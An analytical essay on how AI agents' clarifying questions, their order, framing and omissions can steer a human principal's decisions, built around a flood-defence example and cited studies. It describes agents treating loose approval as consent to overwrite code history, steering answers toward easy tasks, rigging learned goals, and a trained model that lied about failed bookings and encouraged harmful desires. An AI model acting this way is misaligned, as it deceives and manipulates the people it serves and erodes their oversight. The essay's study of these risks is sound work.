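Software that approves actions on the user's behalf can also mistake one permission for another. When Anthropic studied actions that auto mode wrongly let through, the software had usually recognised the danger but took "approval-shaped evidence" as the user's consent. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to some code, and the software treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A hurried user gives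 many such signs of apparent consent, and an agent can find one to justify almost any action.

### A realistic question budget

How many questions a principal can answer depends on how much thought the questions need and how many agents are asking. Suppose the principal of the flood order oversees ten agents and sets aside an hour a day for their questions. They can give twelve considered answers at five minutes each, or about one per agent, but 360 answers if they spend ten seconds clicking a response to each question. Software that rates supervision by counting clicks would give the principal a higher score for clicking, even if they had read none of the questions.

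For routine tasks, one or two well-chosen questions seem to be enough. The trained clarifier asked about one per task, and REVOIR asked about two in the kitchen. A flood defence justifies more, and five considered answers would take less than half an hour. But if all ten agents had orders of that size, the principal would have to give 50 answers, which would take more than four hours. At the scale of Anthropic's platform, most agents can expect no considered answer from a person on most days, so they have to settle nearly every question by the default rule.

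The agent also has to get some answers before it needs them. If the river rises at three in the morning, the agent cannot wait for the principal to wake up and say whether it may shut the floodgates. It should have asked weeks earlier, even though an answer about the wall would have seemed more valuable then. If no answer arrives in time, the agent should not treat silence as permission. It should follow the default rule, and the principal should know beforehand what the agent would do under that rule.

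A quick "yes" can be a good decision when the choice needs no reflection and a mistake would do little harm, as with brick or concrete. On a matter that is serious or hard to undo, a "yes" should not count as a decision if it came before the principal could have read the question, or if the principal says "yes" to practically everything. An approval is informative only if the same person would have refused a worse request. A "yes" also should not cover more than the question described. For example, permission to "manage the overflow" does not settle whether floodwater may go towards the next village.

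In such cases, the agent should treat the feature as one it never asked about. That is enough to protect the village under a restrictive default, but under a permissive one the agent would also have to ask again. Asking about diversion twice would leave the principal with only three answers for the other eleven features.

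## How the choice and order of questions can decide the outcome

A question divides the plans still open to the agent into groups, one for each possible answer. The agent determines the groups by deciding what to ask. The principal then chooses a group by answering, and the agent chooses a plan from that group.

This holds as long as the principal answers only what the agent asks. A principal who replies "wetland, and keep the water away from the next village" chooses a group and also adds a constraint, but they have to think of the village themselves.

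### Leaving questions out

Suppose the agent with the flood order cares how seven of the twelve features turn out: farmland, levy, road, demolition, diversion, labour and gates. It uses its five questions to ask about the wall, the speed of the work, the trees, access to the river and the facing of the pumping station. The principal answers all five, and the agent follows each answer exactly.

Whatever the answers are, 128 plans stay open, with every combination of the seven features that no question addressed. Under a permissive default, the agent can choose the plan it prefers, even if that plan demolishes houses or diverts water to the next village.

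Every question was honest, and the agent obeyed every answer. Counting the plans still open wouldn't reveal that the choice of questions had affected the outcome either, because any five of the twelve questions would have left 128 plans.

If an agent cares about more than seven features and uses all five questions, it has to ask about at least one feature it cares about. It gives up the least by asking about a feature on which it expects the principal to agree. For example, if it wants the road closed and is sure that the principal does too, it loses nothing by asking about the road.

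An agent that misjudges what matters to the principal can ask the same five questions without intending any of this. A restrictive default would limit the damage whether or not the agent intended it.

### Whether people notice what the agent left out

A principal who reads the finished plan might still catch the diversion. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully people read an AI assistant's answer after it has asked them questions. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the participant had not yet expressed. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

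Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others got an answer straight away. Each person saw three answers, two of which each broke one stated requirement. For people who had answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't.

| Answers with a fault | No questions | Questions, fault in a part asked about | Questions, fault in the part not asked about |
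|---|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted the whole answer | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Participant kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Participant named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 23% | 37% |

People who had answered questions spent less time reading than those who had answered none, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and felt less need to double-check. They also accepted more faulty answers, but almost entirely in the parts the assistant had asked about. On the part it had not asked about, they did about as well as the other group.

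So the experiment doesn't support the simple idea that questions distract people from whatever the agent doesn't ask about. The greater danger may be a fault closely related to a question. For example, a principal who has just chosen a wetland may look less closely at whose land the agent puts it on. But people didn't reliably catch faults in the part the agent didn't ask about either, since they kept the faulty paragraph 59 percent of the time.

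The flood principal would probably find it harder to spot the diversion. Participants could compare the answer with the requirements on the screen, whereas the principal never stated a requirement about the next village. But participants did not have to live with the plans they accepted. Zheng and colleagues also could not tell whether people relaxed because the assistant had asked questions or because its answer visibly followed their preferences.

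### How the order of questions can reverse an answer

The twelve flood features have mostly been independent. Suppose instead that the town must close the riverside road to have its defences before winter. The principal is inclined to agree with "build fast", "building fast requires closing the road" and "keep the road open" when considering each statement alone.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) models a person who considers statements one at a time and starts with an inclination about each. The person follows each inclination unless it conflicts with their earlier answers, in which case the earlier answers prevail. A decision is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order in which the statements are considered.

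| Already accepted | Statement that comes last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build fast; building fast requires closing the road | Keep the road open | The work is fast and the road closes |
| Keep the road open; building fast requires closing the road | Build fast | The road stays open and the work is slow |
| Build fast; keep the road open | Building fast requires closing the road | The principal rejects the third statement |

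The statement considered last is the one that gets overruled. The third outcome is odd because the principal cannot change the engineering by disagreeing with it, and the agent is left with two instructions that it cannot follow together. List thinks that simple acceptance or rejection suits statements about what people should do better than statements of fact.

His own example concerns compulsory national service. Someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that if so, compulsory service is unjustifiable. They are also inclined to believe that service reduces youth crime, and that if it does, it is justifiable. Through logically valid steps, they reject compulsory service if they start with freedom and accept it if they start with crime.

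Earlier answers don't always have to take priority over later ones. List considers giving them priority most plausible where precedent binds the person, where going back on a commitment would damage their credibility, or where reversing a decision would cost too much. The last reason applies if the agent has already signed a contract for fast work. Before that, the principal could change their mind about the speed. But if the newest answer always took priority instead, the order would still decide the outcome.

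The agent could avoid the problem by asking one question about the conflict: "Fast work with the road closed, or slow work with the road open?" This requires one answer instead of three and makes the principal weigh the two things they want against each other. But the agent has to notice the conflict and choose to present it that way. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the same model to explain why how a choice is presented can change what people choose.

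### When the principal is a group

If the principal is a group, such as a town council, the order can matter even if every member is consistent. List describes three members of a government who vote on whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They all agree that increasing all three budgets would require a tax rise, which none of them wants. Each member supports a different pair of increases, so every increase has two votes out of three.

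If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to refuse more for defence. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three increases and then have to accept a tax rise they all opposed. Someone who wants more defence spending would therefore put the tax vote last.

List proves that no voting rule that counts all members equally and always settles every question can prevent this for every possible set of views. A group can avoid the problem by requiring unanimity, though this may leave some questions undecided, or by letting one member decide everything. Majority voting also avoids it if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those in favour are on one side of all those against. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle.

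The order can matter just as much when a group compares complete plans two at a time. Suppose three council members rank four flood plans as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wetland, trees kept | Wetland, trees felled | Low wall | High wall |
| B | High wall | Wetland, trees kept | Wetland, trees felled | Low wall |
| C | Low wall | High wall | Wetland, trees kept | Wetland, trees felled |

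The agent first asks the council's three members to choose between the wetland with its trees and the high wall. B and C vote for the high wall, so it wins. The agent then offers the low wall against the high wall, and the low wall wins with the votes of A and C. Finally, it offers the wetland with the trees felled against the low wall, and the wetland wins with the votes of A and B. All three members voted honestly, but they all prefer the wetland with its trees, which the council rejected in the first vote, to the result.

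McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that whoever controls the agenda can almost always get the plan they want when plans differ along several scales, such as the height of a wall and the size of a levy. The result applies when there is no equilibrium, meaning that every plan would lose a majority vote to some other plan. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a summary of the proof, explains that all the possible plans then belong to a single cycle, so a chain of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached a similar conclusion under weaker assumptions and found that an agenda can even lead to plans that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the council example.

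Real agendas may be less powerful. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. An agent with only five questions also has little room for a long chain of votes. The council members could also have protected themselves if they had known which votes were still to come. If they had kept the wetland with its trees in the first vote, that plan would have beaten both of the remaining ones, and all three members prefer it to the plan they got.

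### When the order cannot matter

For a single principal, two conditions together make the order irrelevant. The principal's views must be consistent, and the agent must ask every question.

List proves that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a statement if, and only if, the person's inclinations conflict over it. Inclinations can conflict even if they never include both a statement and its denial. The principal's three inclinations about the road include no such pair, but the three statements cannot all be true together.

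Consistency has to include drawing the conclusions that follow from one's views. Suppose the principal wants fast work and accepts that it requires closing the road, but has no view yet on the closure. If the agent asks about the closure first, the principal has no answer. If it asks last, the principal agrees, because the closure follows from what they have already said. These responses don't contradict each other, but the agent gets the principal's explicit consent only if it asks about the closure last.

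List defines a path as an order that includes every statement, so it is easy to overlook the condition that the agent asks every question. A question budget breaks this condition even if the person is perfectly consistent.

Suppose the flood principal has firm and compatible views on all twelve features. The agent could ask about them in about 479 million orders, all of which would lead to the same plan if it asked all twelve questions. If it stops after five, the order determines which questions the principal never hears. The principal can protect the village if the question about diversion comes fifth, but if it comes sixth, the agent decides under a permissive default, however consistent the principal's views are.

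### The right to decide and control over the decision

The principal can still overrule the agent on diversion at any time, whether or not the agent has asked about it, but they have no reason to do so if they don't know that the plan includes it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the same situation in firms. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

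In their model, a boss hires a subordinate to find a project. The projects look alike at first and some are very bad, so a boss who knows nothing about them will not pick one herself. Both can make an effort to learn what each project is worth. If the boss finds out, she chooses her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because she expects it to be better than doing nothing.

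Let B be the value to the boss of her favourite project, and α the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If she learns the facts with probability E and he learns them with probability e, her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is 100 points, α is 0.5, E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The boss's expected gain is 20 + 36 = 56 points. She always has formal authority, but she makes the real choice only 20 percent of the time. The subordinate makes it 72 percent of the time, and in the other 8 percent neither knows enough to act. If α were 1, her expected gain would be 92 points even though she would decide no more often, so losing control harms her little when the subordinate wants nearly the same things.

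When a boss is overloaded or rushed, real authority shifts to the subordinate, because the boss has less time to learn the facts. The principal with ten agents is both overloaded and rushed. Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in overload, because a subordinate who expects less interference will work harder to find good projects. It is unclear whether this applies to AI agents, since they may not put in less effort when they are less likely to get their way.

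Clarifying questions inform the principal only about the features the agent mentions. After the five questions in the omission example, the principal has real authority over the choice between brick and concrete but only formal authority over diversion. The subordinate in the model likewise chooses which of his findings to pass on.

Formal authority can still be useful to someone who lacks information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who knows that one of the projects worth considering would harm her, but not which one. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. Similarly, the flood principal could refuse to approve any plan until the agent had shown where the water would go. The principal would have to know what sort of harm to worry about and be able to check the evidence.

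### Asking which questions to ask

Five yes-or-no answers are not enough for the agent to return control of the agenda by asking the principal which five features they want to decide. Choosing one of the 792 possible sets takes about 9.6 bits of information, and five answers carry at most five bits. Asking "do you want to decide this?" about each of the twelve features would take twelve answers, which would have been enough to settle all twelve features directly. If the agent offers a shortlist instead, someone has to choose the shortlist. Asking the principal to choose it raises the same problem again, and each round uses up some of their attention.

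An open question, such as "What else should I ask you about?", requires only one answer and lets the principal name a subject. This works only if the principal thinks of the right one. In a preliminary study for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants found it hard to specify what they wanted and noticed some of the agent's decisions only after it had carried them out. When they reviewed its steps, they were often unsure what to examine.

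PISTA, a research tool, shows the steps it plans to take and lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. The user can add, remove, reorder and reword the entries. A list takes less effort to correct than to write, and a user who sees "missing values" may think of something else that belongs there. But PISTA infers the first version of the list, so a user who doesn't know what to look for still depends on what the tool included.

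A person can also write a rule for choosing questions and leave the agent to apply it. In one of the methods that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested, a language model uses a written rule to pick from several candidate questions. It must prefer specific, answerable questions that narrow down what the user means as much as possible, and mark down any that repeat what the conversation has already settled. The user doesn't have to answer anything during the selection. But nothing in the rule concerns harm, so an agent could follow it faithfully on the flood order and still ask about brick before diversion.

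The principal could write a better rule, such as "Always ask me before you harm anyone outside the town, do something that cannot be undone, or give yourself a power that a person has now." They would write it once and use it for every later order. In the flood example, this rule would plausibly require questions about diversion, demolition, the trees and the floodgates. The agent could then choose only the fifth question, from the eight remaining features. If the principal answers correctly, they rule out diversion and demolition, and all 128 remaining plans are acceptable to them.

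The agent still has to interpret the instruction, as it would any general rule. If it asks whether the instruction covers a concrete wall, which is hard to undo, it uses up a question. The regress therefore returns, but only for doubtful cases.

The instruction may also require more questions than the principal can answer. If it covers a third of the features, an agent that sees 40 features would have to ask about 13. With a budget of five questions, it would again choose which to ask. The principal can prevent this by setting a restrictive default for everything the instruction covers, so that any question the agent doesn't ask is treated as if the principal had said no. The boss in the footnote has the same protection, because she approves nothing until she has seen the evidence.

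A few general instructions can therefore stop the regress for the kinds of harm they name, as long as the agent treats silence as a no. A principal can be safe from the outcomes they fear most without choosing every question, provided they have thought of those outcomes in general terms. The rule about harm, irreversible acts and new powers would not obviously make the agent ask who pays the levy or who gets the work, so the agent could still decide both on its own.

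## When an agent gains by steering the answers

An agent that chooses the questions can influence the result, but it has a reason to do so only if some answers suit it better than others. Yudkowsky argues that, by default, some answers will. If an agent's goal depends partly on what its users do, the agent can get closer to the goal by changing their behavior. This also applies to an agent whose goal is to carry out instructions, because it succeeds more often when the instructions are easy.

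Suppose the flood agent would succeed 90 percent of the time if told to restore a wetland and 60 percent of the time if told to build a wall. If a neutral question is equally likely to get either answer, the agent's expected success rate is 75 percent. A question that raised the chance of "wetland" to 80 percent would raise that rate to 84 percent. Before the principal has answered, an agent whose only goal is to do what the principal says can therefore gain by steering the answer, even if it has no preference for wetlands and wishes the principal no harm.

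Yudkowsky adds that this holds "unless otherwise averted", so designers may be able to prevent it. Much depends on whether the agent aims to satisfy wishes the principal already has or whatever the principal says later.

### A child asks a parent about a career

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while they pursue it. In its main example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent. The parent gives a definite answer, and the child adopts it as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so the banker goal brings a reward of 10 and the doctor goal a reward of 1.

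The rule "adopt the answer you get" has different properties depending on what the child believes the parents would say.

| What the child believes | Chance of the banker goal after asking the mother | After asking the father | The learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
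| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree on the right career for the child, the answer is fixed before the child asks. Either parent will give the same answer, so the child cannot change it by choosing whom to ask.

If the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent they ask, so the child can't shift the expected result by choosing whom to ask. But sometimes the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In those cases, the child's choice of parent decides which career they pursue, and no fact about the world makes either answer the right one.

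A child who knows how the parents disagree can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother brings 10 and asking the father brings 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues say that this is not really learning. The flood agent would be in the same position if it knew that the mayor favoured a wetland and the town engineer favoured a wall, and it could take its orders from either.

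### The two definitions

Let h be the complete record of what an agent does and observes. Each possible goal R is a reward function that scores every such record. The agent starts with probabilities ξ for the possible worlds μ, and its learning rule ρ assigns each goal a probability P(R | h, ρ) given h.

The rule is uninfluenceable if there is some η, which assigns probabilities to the goals in each world, such that for every goal and every record

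P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all worlds μ

In words, the world determines the goal, and the agent's questions only provide evidence about which world it is in.

For the other definition, let e(h) be the average of the possible goals after record h, each weighted by its probability P(R | h, ρ). The rule is unriggable if, after any partial record hₘ, the sum

Σ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(h), over all complete records h

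is the same for every policy π the agent could follow. In words, nothing the agent does can change the goal it expects to end up with on average. If some policy can change it, the rule is riggable.

The child with independent parents passes the second test but fails the first. Suppose a suitable η existed. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" may be in a world where both parents would say "banker" or one where only the mother would. The child is certain of the banker goal, so η must give it a probability of 1 in both worlds. But a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" may also be in the world where only the mother would say "banker", so η must give the doctor goal a probability of 1 there too, which is impossible because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

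Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable rule has the same average goals as some uninfluenceable rule if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the matching uninfluenceable rule can assign goals that nobody would choose. For the child with independent parents, if both parents would answer "banker", it assigns a goal of one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance to someone who relies on an unriggable rule.

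### Losing at chess on purpose

A chess example shows how an agent can gain by manipulating even an unriggable rule. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins instead. The chance that its goal is "white wins" is one half either way, so the rule is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

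Counting how often the agent ended up with each goal would not reveal the swap. Similarly, an agent could change its questions and lead many of its principals to the wrong choice, even if half of them still choose a wall and half a wetland, as before.

A riggable rule can also make an agent waste effort. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever goal the child ends up with. A child who knows that only she would say "banker" still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by the standards of both careers, because of the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent doing its best under an unriggable rule never accepts a loss that is certain whatever the goal. With a riggable rule, some relabelling of the goals always leads to such a loss. A flood agent with a riggable rule might wait a month for a more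 pliable official to return from holiday, even if every possible principal would want the work to start at once.

### Acting on the answer someone would have given

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning rule uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent cannot change its goal if the goal is what somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. But if the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. The remedy is to make the goal whatever somebody would have written if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what the goal would have been.

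In general, the designers pick a default policy π and define the goal in each world as what the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over all records h

For the flood order, the default policy could be to give the principal a standard questionnaire. The agent could ask other questions, but the replies would count only as evidence of how the principal would have answered the standard ones, so the agent would gain nothing by asking leading questions. However, this approach gives whoever writes the questionnaire a lot of control, and the agent has to estimate answers it may never hear.

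Avoiding riggable learning rules also limits how far people can change the goal later. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning rule that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This conflicts with Herd's proposal for an instruction-following agent, whose goal includes the principal's future instructions so that the principal can change their mind.

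### Pointless questions and questions left unasked

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated grid. The father is one step from the agent's starting square and the mother two steps in the other direction. Money lies on one neighbouring square and a stethoscope on another. The money is worth 10 to an agent with the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 to an agent with the doctor goal, and the agent loses 0.1 for each step. The first parent the agent asks determines its goal. If it asks nobody, each goal keeps a weight of one half.

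A second agent used the counterfactual remedy, with "go and ask the mother" as the default policy. Its goal was therefore whatever the mother would say if asked, and the researchers scored both agents by that goal.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money immediately | 9.9 |
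| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | Does the same | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent hears it, so the agent walks over to ask her and learns nothing new. In the third, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree.

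The second case matters most for clarifying questions. Both parents would answer "doctor", leaving the agent with a goal worth at most 1 point. If it asks nobody, it still gives the banker goal half the weight, so taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points by its own measure. It therefore avoids a question whose answer it could predict. The flood agent has a similar reason to avoid asking about diversion if the default is permissive, but not if it is restrictive.

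The grid has only twelve squares, and the researchers built the incentives into it. The results show what an agent that maximises such a score would do, but they don't show that language models behave this way.

### When the wishes come before the question

An agent that asks questions because the answers are useful may have no reason to steer them. Suppose each principal already wants either a wetland or a wall as a defence, with equal probability. A wetland is worth 90 points to a principal who wants one, a wall is worth 60 to a principal who wants that, and the wrong defence is worth nothing. If the agent asks a neutral question and follows the answer, the average value is 75 points.

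Now suppose the agent could word the question so that everyone says "wetland". It would learn nothing from the answer. It would do best to restore the wetland, which is what the principal wants half the time, and it would average 45 points. Steering would lose it 30 points. The robot in an assistance game has the same reason to want a true answer.

This depends on the agent knowing how its wording affects the answer. An agent that took every answer of "wetland" at face value would credit itself with 90 points each time, so it would have good reason to keep asking the leading question.

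The principal's wishes must also exist before the question is asked, and current methods generally assume that they do. To forecast answers in the kitchen task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model play a user who already holds certain preferences. If the user is flexible, the model is told to choose arbitrarily and mention the other acceptable options. This fits people who don't mind either way, but someone can also be undecided about something very important to them. Deng and colleagues also treat the user's intent as fixed before the question when they derive the reward for their clarifier.

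If the principal has no settled wish and comes to want whatever they answer, the leading question brings 90 points and the neutral one 75. The goal then depends on which question the agent asks, as it did for the child who could pick a parent.

Most groups of principals would include both kinds of people. Let q be the share who come to want whatever they answer. If the agent asks everyone the leading question, it averages

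90q + 45(1 − q)

points, which is more than 75 only if q is above two-thirds. But if it can recognise the undecided principals and lead only them, it averages 90q + 75(1 − q), which is more than 75 whenever there are any such people. A test on principals with firm views would then find no steering at all.

### Whose wishes count when the question changes them

Whether an undecided principal who ends up happy with a wetland has lost anything depends on which of their wishes should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this question with a model in which an AI system's actions can change a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as well as the world.

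In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now rates this at −100 points, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third, so it converts him. Neither exposing Bob nor leaving him alone is best by the standards of both versions of him.

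Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score such a system and find a weakness in each.

| Scoring rule | Whose wishes count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change them early |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | It can lock people into wishes they would have outgrown |
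| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the AI | It gives no credit for helping people improve their wishes |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the AI must not alter how the wishes develop | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Privileged | A set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
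| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | All the sets the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

If an agent asks its questions and then judges the plan by how satisfied the principal is at the end, it is using the final rule, which leaves it free to steer the principal's answers. Scoring the plan by the principal's initial wishes would protect them on demolition if they already had a view about it. But it gives no guidance on matters they had never considered, which are the ones an agent most needs to ask about.

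The last rule in the table accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of wishes the principal could come to have. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would probably often recommend it. For example, the town would get no flood defences if each design were worse than doing nothing according to at least one of those sets of wishes.

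Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for a preference helps to form it, so AI systems cannot avoid influencing people. They cite psychological research in which making a choice changed people's later preferences most when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If that holds for clarifying questions, an agent could sway the principal in the flood example more easily about access to the river than about knocking down houses. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, but their paper is a theoretical sketch with no experiments.

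Their model separates the system's actions, which the AI chooses, from the way it presents options and asks for input, which designers and institutions control. An agent that writes its own clarifying questions controls both. Separating them would mean taking the wording, or even the choice of questions, away from the agent. Carroll and colleagues count any change from what would have happened without the system as influence, good or bad. By that definition, even a fair question influences the principal if it makes them think about river access for the first time.

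### Training that rewards convenient questions

A model can learn to steer users' answers without calculating what it would gain. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model try many replies and make the ones that score well more likely. If the score measures completed tasks or satisfied users, questions that lead to easy requests will tend to be followed by high scores, and the model will ask them more often, even if nobody intended it.

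Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training of this kind can produce manipulation. They trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had worked, to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or to ignore the failure and request more information. The last two can look like clarifying questions, but they helped the model avoid admitting the failure.

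In another task, the model played a therapist, and only 2 percent of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful desires. It learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful desires, while treating the others properly. This resembles the flood agent that leads only undecided principals. Extra safety training and filtering by another language model were only partly effective, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers chose tasks in which they expected harmful behaviour, so the results show that it can emerge but don't measure how common it is in commercial systems.

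Two studies from 2026 examine training agents to ask clarifying questions. Deng and colleagues first trained their clarifier with a cooperative simulated user, and it soon asked almost only vague questions, such as whether the user had anything to add. The simulated user responded to each one by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, so the clarifier earned a high reward, but asking vague questions failed on tasks that needed precise ones. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user that answered vague questions with "No, that's all."

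*InfoPO* (2026) rewards an agent when a reply changes what the agent does next. Of the turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8 percent were questions about specific details the task required, and 12.4 percent were general open questions. The method normally gives this reward less weight when differences in task success give the agent enough to learn from. When the researchers removed this adjustment, general questions became much more common. Some agents trained by other methods instead asked fewer and fewer questions and acted before they knew enough.

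Training on task success can also conflict with what a user wants from a conversation. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scores chat assistants separately on completing tasks and on meeting the needs of simulated users. In one travel conversation, the assistant postponed a choice, as the user wanted. It got full marks for the user's needs but zero for the task because it had recorded no choice. With self-doubting users, assistants had their highest average task score (78.7) and their lowest average needs score (37.1). The benchmark did not train the assistants, but training on the task score alone would not reward them for giving a hesitant user time to think.

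Simulated users can distort training in other ways. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards even as it got worse at the tasks. A more varied simulated user prevented the decline.

None of these studies tests whether training leads an agent to choose clarifying questions with convenient answers. Deng and colleagues and *InfoPO* come closest, but they found agents asking vague questions or too few, not steering users towards easy tasks. A direct test could use simulated principals who are partly undecided and make one answer much easier to carry out than the others. It could then measure whether training on task success changes which questions the agent asks and how often it gets the easy answer.

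## How wording, options and accompanying information change the answer

An agent can ask about the right feature at the right moment and still influence the answer. It has to choose the question's wording, the options to offer, and usually some facts to give the principal. These choices frame the question, and each can change what people say they want.

### Wording

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked two groups of students to choose between two programmes for responding to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble.

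| Version | Certain result | Gamble | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

Both versions describe the same programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge results as gains or losses from some starting point, and tend to avoid risk with gains but gamble to avoid losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. The first version leaves the fate of the other 400 people unstated, so some students may have misread it, but a principal could misread an agent's question in the same way.

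Suppose 600 riverside houses are at risk of flooding. A wall would certainly protect 200 of them, and a wetland has a one in three chance of protecting them all. An agent that wants to restore the wetland can describe each option by the number of houses lost. If principals responded as the students did, 78 percent would choose the wetland, compared with 28 percent if the agent gave the number saved. For the agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time with a wetland and 60 percent with a wall, this change of wording would raise the expected success rate from 68 to 83 percent.

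Splitting one decision into two questions can also change the result. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the certain gain, most took the risky loss, and 73 percent took both. Together, these choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens, but only 3 percent chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and showed another 86 people the two totals, all 86 chose the better one. An agent that asks about the flood plan one feature at a time leaves the principal to add up the results.

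Questions that mean nearly the same thing can get different answers too. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* describes a survey that Rugg published in 1941. One version asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other asked whether it should "forbid" them. Far more people said no to allowing the speeches than said yes to forbidding them. Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. An agent that wanted to fence off the river would therefore be more likely to get the answer it wanted by asking "Should the town allow people to walk there?" than "Should the town forbid it?"

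A question can also contain a claim. "Which end of the riverside road should we close first?" assumes that the road will close. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested how such questions affect witnesses. Their 200 participants watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot.

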